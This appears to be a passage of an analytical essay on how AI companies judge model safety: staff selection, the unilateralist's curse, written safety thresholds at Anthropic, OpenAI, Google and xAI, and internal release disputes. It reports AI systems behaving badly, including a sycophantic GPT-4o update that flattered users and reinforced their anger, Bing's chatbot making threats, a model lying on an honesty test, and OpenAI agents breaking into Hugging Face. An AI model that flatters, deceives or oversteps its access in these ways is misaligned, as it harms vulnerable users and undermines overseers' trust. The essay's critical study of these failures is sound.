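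Founders chose to start a company that others might have judged too risky. Cowgill and colleagues cite the theory that founders tend to be the people who most overrate their chances. Optimism may also help a company by motivating staff and making them willing to accept shares in place of some of their pay. An AI company might therefore prefer optimists for reasons unrelated to safety.

### When any one company can act

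Selection also happens between companies. Because of the winner's curse discussed earlier, the company most likely to release a model is the one that most overrates the model's safety. This can happen even when companies aren't trying to win a market and all want only what is best for the world.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who could each take some action that affects everybody. Each person's estimate of the action's value is as likely to be too high as too low, and each acts if their estimate is above zero. If the action is harmful, one person mistakenly judging it beneficial is enough for it to happen. They call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859 and reportedly said that a few "could do little harm".

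Suppose five companies each estimate the chance that the same kind of model is aligned. Their estimates are right on average, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of five percentage points. On average, the most optimistic of the five will overestimate the chance by 1.16 standard deviations, or about six points. If the true chance is 80%, that company will put it at about 86%. It will think it is taking a 14% risk when the risk is 20%.

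The table shows how this grows with the number of companies. Its last column assumes that releasing the model would be a mistake, with a value one standard deviation below zero. A single company would recognize this and hold back 84% of the time. With five companies, the chance that all hold back is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so there is a 58% chance that at least one releases the model.

| Number of companies | How far the most optimistic overrates safety, in standard deviations | Chance that at least one makes the harmful release |
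|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 29% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82% |

AI companies' errors in judging safety are probably correlated, since the companies use similar tests and hire from the same pool of people. If half of the variance in their errors were common to all five, the most optimistic company would overrate safety by 0.82 standard deviations on average, instead of 1.16. But shared errors would also sometimes make all five too optimistic at once, and then none of them could warn the others.

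Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should act alone less often. One way is for each to ask what she should believe if everyone else were less optimistic than she is. In one of their examples, where the errors have a standard deviation of 1, two people should each act only if their estimate is at least 0.54, and four people only if it is at least 1. By this reasoning, a company about to release something its rivals have held back should treat their caution as evidence against its own judgment.

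The same argument applies in reverse to vetoes. If an action's true benefit equals one standard deviation of the error in people's estimates, and any of five people can block it, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them will. A company that gave every safety reviewer a veto would therefore hold back many aligned models. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support a rule against acting alone, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay that defends acting alone, emphasizes this concession.

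How well the theory fits AI depends on who bears the harm. If a model deletes a customer's files, most of the damage falls on that customer and the company that released the model, so the caution of four rivals still does some good. But if a model could cause a disaster for everyone, the most optimistic company could put everyone at risk by releasing it, even if its rivals held back.

### Comparing staff with outsiders

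A survey could test whether AI companies' staff are less worried than the wider field by comparing their answers with the field's. Katja Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger and Joe Carlsmith both put similar risks at 10% or more, which makes them at least as worried as roughly half of those surveyed. But two people who chose to publish their views may not be representative of AI companies' staff.

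Asking a company's whole staff the same question would be better, but the answers could still mislead if worried employees were more likely to respond. Suppose 30% of a company's 1,000 employees put the risk at 10% or more, compared with 40% of outsiders. If 40% of the worried employees answer the survey but only 20% of the others do, there will be 120 worried answers and 140 unworried ones. About 46% of respondents will be worried, so the staff will look more worried than outsiders even though they are less worried.

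A good survey would also have to separate selection from changes after people join. Asking only current staff would not show whether they arrived unworried, became less worried at work, or learned something reassuring that outsiders don't know. The study of people with two job offers used a better method. One could ask everyone who gets an offer from an AI company how dangerous they think AI is, compare those who accept with those who decline, and ask those who accepted the same question a year later. A difference at the start would show selection, and a later change would show the influence of the job or of new evidence.

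A company might not want to publish the results, since any outcome could embarrass it, but it could still use them internally, as Google did with its markets.

### Who leaves, and why

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that he had disagreed with the company's leadership about its priorities for quite some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world to do his research, so his case also shows how someone can overrate the employer he chose.

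Less is known about why several senior people left OpenAI in 2026. According to Axios, its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had also left by August, as had Joshua Achiam, a former head of mission alignment, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Axios gave no reason for any of these departures. Any of them may have been worried about safety, tired, or attracted by another job.

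Four departures could be ordinary turnover, since people often change jobs in this industry. Suppose a company has 20 senior safety staff, each with a 15% chance of leaving in a given year for ordinary reasons. The chance that four or more leave in that year is about 35%. If all four had given the reason Leike gave, their departures would be much stronger evidence of a problem.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested. Giving up money is good evidence that he meant what he said, but weaker evidence that he was right, because the few people who leave in protest are likely to be among the most worried. If 1,000 people's estimates of the danger differed only by random error, the most worried person would on average overrate it by more than three standard deviations. The least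 worried person would underrate it by as much, but people rarely resign because they think their employer is too careful.

When a worried employee quits in protest, the average remaining employee is slightly less worried, whether or not the person who left was right. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, so the industry as a whole kept him, but the average employee became a little less worried at OpenAI and a little more worried at Anthropic. If worried people keep moving to the companies they think most careful, the other companies will become less cautious, and the least cautious one may set the pace for everyone.

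### The worried people who stay

Plenty of evidence suggests that AI companies do not hire only optimists. Many safety researchers took their jobs because they were worried. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that neither it nor any other company had an adequate plan for safely building AI much smarter than people, and he did not think the benefits at the time justified the risk. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing such systems until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely, and strong public support.

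More than 1,300 employees also signed Pacing the Frontier, an open letter about the speed of AI development. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described pacing as giving companies enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a delay of fixed length. The letter shows that concern extends well beyond a few dissidents. But the signatories would make up only about a quarter of Anthropic's staff even if they all worked there, and the industry has several companies at least that large. Signing also carried little risk, since Axios reported that the frontier companies had jointly backed the letter.

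Someone can also be very worried about AI in general and too confident about her own company's models. People who think working at an AI company makes things worse don't take the job, however worried they are. Those who take it mostly believe their company is more trustworthy than its rivals, or that they can do more good inside it than outside. So AI companies may select more for optimism about themselves than for optimism about AI. If so, a survey only about human extinction would miss this optimism. Researchers would need to ask staff and outsiders how likely a particular company's next model is to be aligned.

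Google's prediction markets gave every trader's bet some weight, but in a release decision a few executives' views usually count most. Suppose half of a company's reviewers put the chance of misalignment at 30%, the other half put it at 10%, and the truth is 20%. An executive who averages their views will be right, but one who mainly trusts the half she has worked with longest could be off by up to ten points in either direction. Hiring more worried people would change the company's conclusion only if she listened to them.

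When worried staff leave, an executive can even end up more confident than she should be. Suppose her most worried reviewer objects to 80% of misaligned models and 20% of aligned ones, like the test in the earlier example about explaining away warnings. If a model has a 20% chance of being misaligned, the reviewer's silence lowers that to 5.9%. Now suppose the reviewer resigns, and her successor objects to 30% of misaligned models and 5% of aligned ones. The successor's silence lowers the risk only to 15.6%, but an executive who hasn't noticed the difference will still think it is 5.9%.

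Staff can also influence a company by threatening to leave. If Andrew Freedman was right that more OpenAI researchers would have quit without the August 2026 pause, their worry affected what the company did. Sam Altman also told a journalist around then that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", so the company's leadership knew about the problem. It's hard to tell how much worried staff contributed to the pause, because the company had also just had a serious security incident. Freedman expected the length and strength of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside the company.

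## Do written safety thresholds protect judgment or distort it?

A safety threshold is a written level of capability or risk at which a company says it will add safeguards or stop. By setting the threshold in advance, the company can try to protect its judgment from its staff's hopes and deadlines.

Suppose that in January, before Calder 3 exists, Calder announces that it will hold back any model with more than five serious violations in 2,000 tasks. The chief executive has no violations to explain away yet and doesn't know which side of the limit the model will fall on. In June, the model commits six. She may still notice that one task had ambiguous instructions, but now she has to ask for an exception in front of people who know the limit. Calder might still set a generous limit in January, because its staff already know they will want to release something.

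Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these frameworks. Anthropic's original policy set out the safeguards required at each level of model capability. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development and release.

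Most of these thresholds concern what a model can do rather than whether it is aligned. But some determine how much evidence of alignment a company must produce. For example, if an Anthropic model could do the work of a junior researcher, the company had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that dropped the pause commitment. It kept its existing safeguards but turned some of the stronger ones it had promised for later models into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised a public Risk Report every three to six months and a list of non-binding safety goals. Anthropic said it made the change mainly because it didn't want to fall behind less careful rivals by stopping alone, and because it thought the old policy gave it an incentive not to find that a model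 had crossed a threshold.

### The case against costly thresholds

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, had helped to devise such policies in 2023 with METR, an independent organization that tests AI models. When the new version came out, he explained why he had changed his mind. The old policy would have required Anthropic to protect its models from theft by state-backed hackers once the models reached the next thresholds, which the company's leaders thought could happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that much security in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much.

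Staff therefore knew that finding a model over the line could badly damage the company. Karnofsky also thought a pause would do the public little good, because rivals would carry on. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes him describing "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky also felt pressure to declare that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments as a result.

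Karnofsky had argued for the change for about a year, so he had an interest in making the old policy look harmful. But few employees would invent a story about pressure on their own company's risk assessments. His report of the pressure is better evidence than his assurance that it had no effect, since the auditors in the experiments described earlier believed their own biased estimates.

Karnofsky thinks safety thresholds work best when they demand something difficult but achievable, and he doesn't think all of them distort judgment. His example is Anthropic's protection against people who trick its models into helping them make chemical or biological weapons. Many teams with other priorities had to cooperate, and a public standard gave them a reason to do it. He believes Anthropic would not otherwise have protected its models as well, though he is unsure whether it was worth all the effort.

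### The grey zone

Anthropic turned on those protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its models helping novices build such weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls the gap between these two positions a "grey zone" and expects companies to spend a long time in it.

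The kind of test companies use helps explain the gap. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous ability, and a company gives them all a test that every dangerous model and half of the harmless ones pass. A model that fails is certainly harmless. But 550 models pass, and only 100 of those are dangerous, so passing raises the chance of danger from 10% to just 18%. The test can therefore rule out the ability but can't confirm it. As models improve, more of the harmless ones pass too. Once 90% of them do, passing raises the chance of danger only to 11%, so the company learns almost nothing from a pass.

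Karnofsky argues that the original policies assumed a clear threshold, which companies would reach early enough to prevent harm but with enough evidence to alarm governments. A company that paused when the evidence was ambiguous might seem alarmist without cause, while its rivals raised money and recruited staff more easily.

Some critics think the grey zone is exactly where the commitment should have applied. They argue that if a company has to show that a model is safe before going ahead, it should stop when it can't. Robert Lund faced the same choice before the Challenger launch, when he couldn't prove that the rocket would fail. On this view, the old rule gave a clear answer, but Anthropic thought it would lose too much by following it.

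Karnofsky argues that costly thresholds distort judgment and that a company shouldn't pause alone. The second argument would be a reason to drop the commitment even if everyone's judgment were perfect. A critic could accept the first argument and still want to keep the pause, but have someone else judge when the company had crossed the line.

### Sixteen employees and a threshold

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, shortly before it changed the policy. The company had to judge whether the model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. According to the system card, Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests Anthropic used to rule this out. In one, it made a program run 427 times as fast, above the threshold of 300. Because the tests could no longer rule out that ability, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff.

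Sixteen people answered the survey's question about whether the model would probably be able to replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on better tools for it. Eleven called this unlikely, three called it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Several of the last five had also said things that seemed inconsistent with their answers, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It also reported that none of the 16 believed the model had crossed the threshold.

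It was reasonable to question answers that seemed inconsistent, but Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers were inconvenient. Suppose four of the 16 really thought the model had crossed the threshold, 12 didn't, and a quarter of each group misread the question. Six people would say yes, three of them by mistake. Checking only those six would lower the count to three, while checking everyone would also find the person who had said no by mistake and bring the count to four.

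METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) later found that the lowest answer staff could choose in the survey was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have appeared to show unanimous agreement that the model was below the threshold. Staff also read in the survey that it would help decide whether the model had crossed the threshold, and the key question appeared under a label about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might have nudged people towards lower answers. Based on its own experiments with software developers, METR also doubted that staff could accurately estimate AI's effect on their work.

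One of the five never directly answered the question, even after Anthropic followed up. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question. METR thought it would be more accurate to say that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one hadn't answered, and it expected Anthropic to correct its report. METR had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

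METR still agreed that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied largely on its own tests and on the model's months of public use, during which nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating research in a dangerous field. So Anthropic's conclusion about the model was probably right, but the survey didn't justify it.

Anthropic was fairly candid about this. It called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and wrote that it was in a gray zone. It also published the report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk that crossing the threshold would have required. But this precaution was a small burden, since the threshold required only that report and a level of security the company already had. The survey is therefore a weak test of Karnofsky's claim, which is about thresholds that could force a pause.

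Anthropic changed one of its tests for the next biological weapons threshold, which would have been much more expensive to cross. In the test, PhD-level experts used the model to help them write instructions for reconstructing a virus, and Anthropic counted the critical mistakes out of a possible 18. The company had earlier decided that an average below 4.5 would be an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8, which it thought better reflected how hard it is to turn written instructions into laboratory work.

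People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 mistakes, so the change did not affect the result. But a later model whose users averaged 3 mistakes would have triggered the old warning and not the new one. Users of the previous model, Opus 4.5, had averaged 5.6 mistakes, and Anthropic cited Opus 4.6's slightly weaker performance when it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. The Opus 4.6 group had three days for the task and the earlier group had four, which Anthropic acknowledged might explain some of the difference.

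In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz responded to the use of an employee survey with "Yikes". He thought Anthropic was right to release the model, but that its process was breaking down and wasn't on track to reliably get the right answer for Opus 5. He thought every other company's system was worse.

When Anthropic rewrote its policy later that month, it dropped the threshold the survey had covered. The new threshold is the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic had already planned for that higher level, but it no longer promised the written case that the lower one had required.

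### A dispute about which safeguards applied

OpenAI faced a similar decision with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model also released in February 2026. The company's Preparedness Framework rates dangerous abilities as High or Critical. The model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but was treating it as High because it couldn't rule this out. A High rating requires extra safeguards, so this decision counts against the idea that companies always find their models below the threshold.

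The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then argued that OpenAI's framework also required safeguards against misalignment. According to Gallagher's account of the group's findings, OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the system card that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. The company said that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that it had meant these safeguards to apply only if a model could also work independently over long periods, and that it had no robust way to test for that.

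Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53, a California law that requires large AI companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". After the Hugging Face break-in that July, the Midas Project's founder said the models involved seemed to have reached Critical. When Fortune (2026) asked OpenAI whether they had, it did not answer.

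OpenAI may have been right about what it had intended, but it treated two kinds of uncertainty differently. It added safeguards when it couldn't rule out dangerous cyber ability, but when it couldn't measure independence, it concluded that the misalignment safeguards didn't apply. Under the second approach, a company never has to use a safeguard that depends on an ability nobody can measure.

The law may also encourage companies to write vaguer rules and promise less, since they can be fined for breaking their own frameworks. Gallagher reports that Anthropic wrote a separate and much thinner document to satisfy SB 53 and kept its detailed policy voluntary. The pressure is probably modest, since the maximum fine is $1 million per violation and Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

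Google gave a different kind of answer the same month. It had promised new risk evaluations whenever an update materially increased performance. It then updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that the mode ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the group to suspect that Deep Think had been running on a new model. Under Google's first answer, an update that more than doubled a test score would not require a new evaluation.

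### An honesty limit of 50%

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a limit that concerned alignment directly. Its August 2025 policy ruled out releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models say things they don't believe when given a reason to lie. About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that had scored 71.9%. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported that the release violated the policy, according to company documents.

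xAI's answer, as Gallagher reports it, was that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit didn't apply. This isn't absurd, because a programming tool gets fewer questions on which a lie could mislead the public. But a programming agent can also lie about whether it ran a test or deleted a file, and Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is greater for models that act on their own. If xAI had meant to exempt coding models, it could have written the exemption into a policy it had published only a week earlier.

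xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just under the limit. If the test had 1,000 questions, a model's score would typically vary by about 1.6 percentage points by chance, so 49% would be hard to distinguish from 51%. The score might reflect real improvement, or xAI might have trained the model until it passed. Karnofsky worries about the second possibility when staff consider a rule unreasonable, because they may aim to satisfy its wording and forget its purpose.

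The numerical threshold did prevent one kind of distortion. Nobody could argue that 71.9% was below 50%, so the company could only argue that the rule covered something else, and outsiders could judge that argument. Anthropic's survey, by contrast, left plenty of room for interpretation.

In all of these cases, the companies interpreted their rules in a way that let them release their models. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because watchdogs look for broken promises and have less reason to write about a company that meets its own standard. The Midas Project is also the accuser in the OpenAI case. A fairer test would count how often companies decided that a model had crossed a threshold, out of all the models that came close.

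### Did dropping the commitment help?

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to prefer it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could have paused as promised and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used an exception that let it weaken its safeguards if a rival was reaching the same threshold without equivalent ones, which would have given it an incentive to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could admit that it wouldn't keep the promise, which they considered the most honest choice. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause.

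Mowshowitz agreed that admitting it was better than pretending. But he argued that the promise had worked because breaking it would anger people, and that Anthropic had therefore removed what made it spend money on safety. He also thought that many people, including some employees, had relied on the promise. He now treats the company's commitments as statements of intent, and has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if it ever pauses for a long time at real cost.

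Whether a milder rule is safer depends on how much each rule distorts judgment and how much danger a pause removes. Suppose ten models have crossed a threshold. If the rule requires a pause, staff recognize only three of the ten crossings. If it requires a published report and added monitoring, they recognize nine. Suppose also that a pause removes all the danger from a model, while monitoring removes a fifth.

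| | Crossing means a pause | Crossing means a report and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Models that staff recognize as over the line | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Models wrongly described as below it | 7 | 1 |
| Share of the total danger removed | 30% | 18% |

The strict rule prevents more harm here, although it leads the company to misjudge seven models. But if a rival would soon release something similar, so that a pause removed only half the danger, the strict rule would remove 15% of the total, less than the milder one. Karnofsky's confidence that rivals would carry on therefore matters as much to his case as the pressure he felt.

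Under the new policy, staff no longer have to worry that an unwelcome finding will force a pause. They still have commercial reasons to prefer a reassuring one, because a finding of danger in a Risk Report would alarm customers and investors.

Outsiders have also lost some evidence. Previously, they could compare 427 with 300, or the first answers to the survey with the final ones, because Anthropic had said what it was testing for. When Anthropic wrote in July that Claude Opus 5 had "no new concerning alignment properties", it gave no number that a later result could contradict. If Anthropic rated a model's risk as high in a future Risk Report and explained why it was releasing the model anyway, that would be good evidence that the change had made staff freer to report bad news.

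The new reports have already produced some evidence that the old policy did not. METR found the missing survey answer while reviewing Anthropic's first Risk Report, although Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. Anthropic has promised such reviews only for much more capable models and under narrow conditions, though it says it wants regular reviews before then. Karnofsky said reviewers without ties to Anthropic are hard to find, partly because its staff have friends in AI safety organizations and may become major donors to them. Williams and Freund worry that in the meantime the company will be "grading its own homework".

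They also feared that other companies would weaken their promises without publishing more in return. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". They still ranked Anthropic first, with a C+, and their finding doesn't show that the other companies were copying it.

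Anthropic reduced the pressure by reducing what it would lose if it found that a model had crossed a threshold. It could instead have kept the original consequences and let outsiders decide, since they would lose nothing by finding against the company. That wouldn't answer Karnofsky's other objection, that rivals would keep going while Anthropic stopped. Only a rule that also bound the rivals would answer it, and Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's own reasoning implies it should be pushing harder for one.

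## What happened when staff said a model was not ready?

Most critics of the threshold decisions were outsiders who saw only what the companies published, but employees who object to a release have usually seen much more. Journalists have reported several such disputes, most of them at OpenAI, and managers usually went ahead with the release. The managers' answers to the objections give some evidence of whether they misjudged the risk or knowingly accepted it.

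Only some of the objections were about alignment. Others were about misuse (people using a model to do harm), security (hackers getting into a company's systems, or a model getting out of a test) or whether a product worked well enough to sell. A manager who ships an unreliable product hasn't necessarily misjudged whether it is aligned.

### Early disputes over chatbots

In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, some OpenAI staff objected to how Replika, an app that let people create AI companions, was using the company's language model. Many users fell in love with their companions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe the argument that followed in memos and internal messages.

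Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the company's technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She and some colleagues thought letting Replika use it was risky, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted.

OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. The objectors got much of what they wanted, although the article doesn't report how far their objections caused the split. The dispute looks like an ordinary disagreement, because the two sides differed mainly over how much risk adults should be allowed to take.

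A company can also release a chatbot knowing that it isn't finished. In 2023, Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine, and the new chatbot made threatening comments and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. This alignment failure started a discussion inside OpenAI about how misaligned models might manipulate people. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told Axios in February 2023 that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab", according to *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. His remark suggests that Microsoft knowingly made a trade-off, more than that it wrongly believed the chatbot was ready.

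### A week to test GPT-4o

The release of GPT-4o in May 2024 was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework, but testers had to fit the work into a single week to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. The Washington Post reported this in July 2024, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, based on three people who spoke anonymously, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process."

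A member of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the timing was "squeezed" and the team agreed afterwards not to do it that way again. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners.

Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, reported that testing lasted nine days and that staff worked more than 20 hours a day during it. One source said that safety teams pleaded with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time, and that she told them the launch date couldn't change. According to the sources, OpenAI scheduled the launch for 13 May to draw attention away from new AI products that Google was due to present on 14 May. OpenAI denied this and said that only its own safety and readiness processes determined when it released models.

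The staff objected to the time allowed for tests, and many expected GPT-4o to pass. The preparedness team had also agreed with the company's leaders in April that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. This was a sensible plan because it let OpenAI act on a bad result without missing its launch date, but it could work only if the result arrived before the launch.

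According to one of Kahn and colleagues' sources, testing wasn't complete when GPT-4o launched, and a safety researcher later found that the model seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, meaning how well a model can change people's views or get them to do things. OpenAI had rated this risk as medium and had said it wouldn't release a model rated high. It replied that the later, higher ratings came from a flaw in the method, and that it was confident in its assessment because hundreds of millions of people had since used GPT-4o safely.

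OpenAI may have been right about the flaw. Its second argument is weak, because the harm from a persuasive model can be hard to see. If there was a 30% chance that GPT-4o was high-risk, and OpenAI would have noticed the harm only one time in ten, months without visible harm would lower that chance only to about 28%.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covers, and Fortune (2025) reported that some critics highlighted the change. The change may have been unrelated to GPT-4o, but it meant that no later model could cross the threshold that the researcher thought GPT-4o had crossed.

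The managers who refused to move the date seem to have made a trade-off, expecting good results. The "medium" rating may have been overconfident, since the label is the same whether testing took a week or three months. The compressed week of testing is well established because an OpenAI staff member confirmed it. The account of the persuasion finding comes from one anonymous source, though OpenAI acknowledged that later tests had produced higher ratings.

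### o1 and the investors

OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model designed to reason through problems step by step, in September 2024. Many of the teams under Murati thought it wasn't ready and wasn't yet a proper product, according to a source who spoke to Kahn and colleagues. Some staff also thought it wasn't safe enough. Sam Altman pushed for a quick release, largely to show investors that OpenAI was still ahead, the source said. The company was then trying to raise as much as $7 billion.

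The team that makes a model's answers more helpful and safer normally finishes before release, but it was still working on o1 after the model came out. OpenAI responded through two board members responsible for safety, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, who said the release had demonstrated rigorous evaluations and that OpenAI had delivered o1 safely.

Much of this dispute was about quality, and most of the account comes from one anonymous source. Altman may have believed that o1 was safe and been less concerned than his staff about its minor flaws. He had a strong commercial reason to release it whether or not it was ready, so that reason alone doesn't show that his judgment was wrong.

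### The update that flattered its users

The best-documented dispute is also the one most clearly about alignment. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered people, encouraged impulsive acts, and reinforced their doubts and anger. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the model wasn't behaving as its developer intended.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the update's sycophancy to how the company trained it. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to write the kinds of answers that score well on a set of reward signals. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

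Some staff had warned earlier that relying too much on users' preferences could make the model unsafe, according to a Wall Street Journal report that ziyunli quotes in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Engineers kept using those preferences because GPT-4o was so popular.

Before the release, OpenAI's usual automated evaluations looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small share of users who try a new version with those of other users. The version that staff called HH did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. But the Model Behavior team, which judges a model's tone by talking to it, thought HH felt off. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

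OpenAI's account is slightly different. It wrote that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that the hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the formal review. The difference matters because "slightly off" is a much weaker warning to a manager than "it flatters people".

OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. A few experts were uneasy about a model version named HH, but its metrics were good. Managers released it because users liked it, and a week later the company called this "the wrong call".

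The A/B test results were less reassuring than they seemed, because users also enjoy flattery. Suppose 20% of such updates are seriously sycophantic, and 90% of the sycophantic ones and 60% of the others do well in A/B tests. A good result would raise the chance that an update is sycophantic from 20% to 27%. If expert testers feel uneasy about 70% of sycophantic updates and 15% of the others, their unease would raise the chance further, to 64%. A manager who took the A/B test as reassuring and the testers' unease as a matter of taste would have put the chance below 20%.

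This looks like sincere overconfidence. OpenAI said it had expected the update to be fairly subtle, and it began withdrawing HH within three days of completing the release. The managers didn't need to twist evidence, because they trusted a measure that already favoured what sold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023, which was controversial inside the company. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure of an update's quality. But a team with no commercial stake might also have trusted a large set of numbers over a few people's impressions.

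OpenAI then restored a version from March, which staff called GG. Altman wrote on X that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. OpenAI kept GG anyway to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. So releasing HH was probably a misjudgment, while restoring GG was a trade-off that OpenAI at least partly understood.

The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH can't have caused most of these crises, since it was public for only a few days, and some of the people might have had a crisis without ChatGPT. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five lawsuits over deaths.

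OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgment. GPT-5, released that August, was less flattering, and a team of psychiatrists at Stanford found it better at detecting mental health problems. But in October, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This doesn't show that managers overruled testers again, but any testers who objected to later updates would have done so under the same pressure.

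The evidence for this dispute is unusually good because OpenAI admitted its mistake and the newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. But OpenAI wrote its review after the public had complained, when it had some reason to describe the problem as a gap in its tests rather than a warning it had ignored.

### E-mails about monitoring

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, The New York Times, September 2026) reports that two employees e-mailed top executives months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The employees worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

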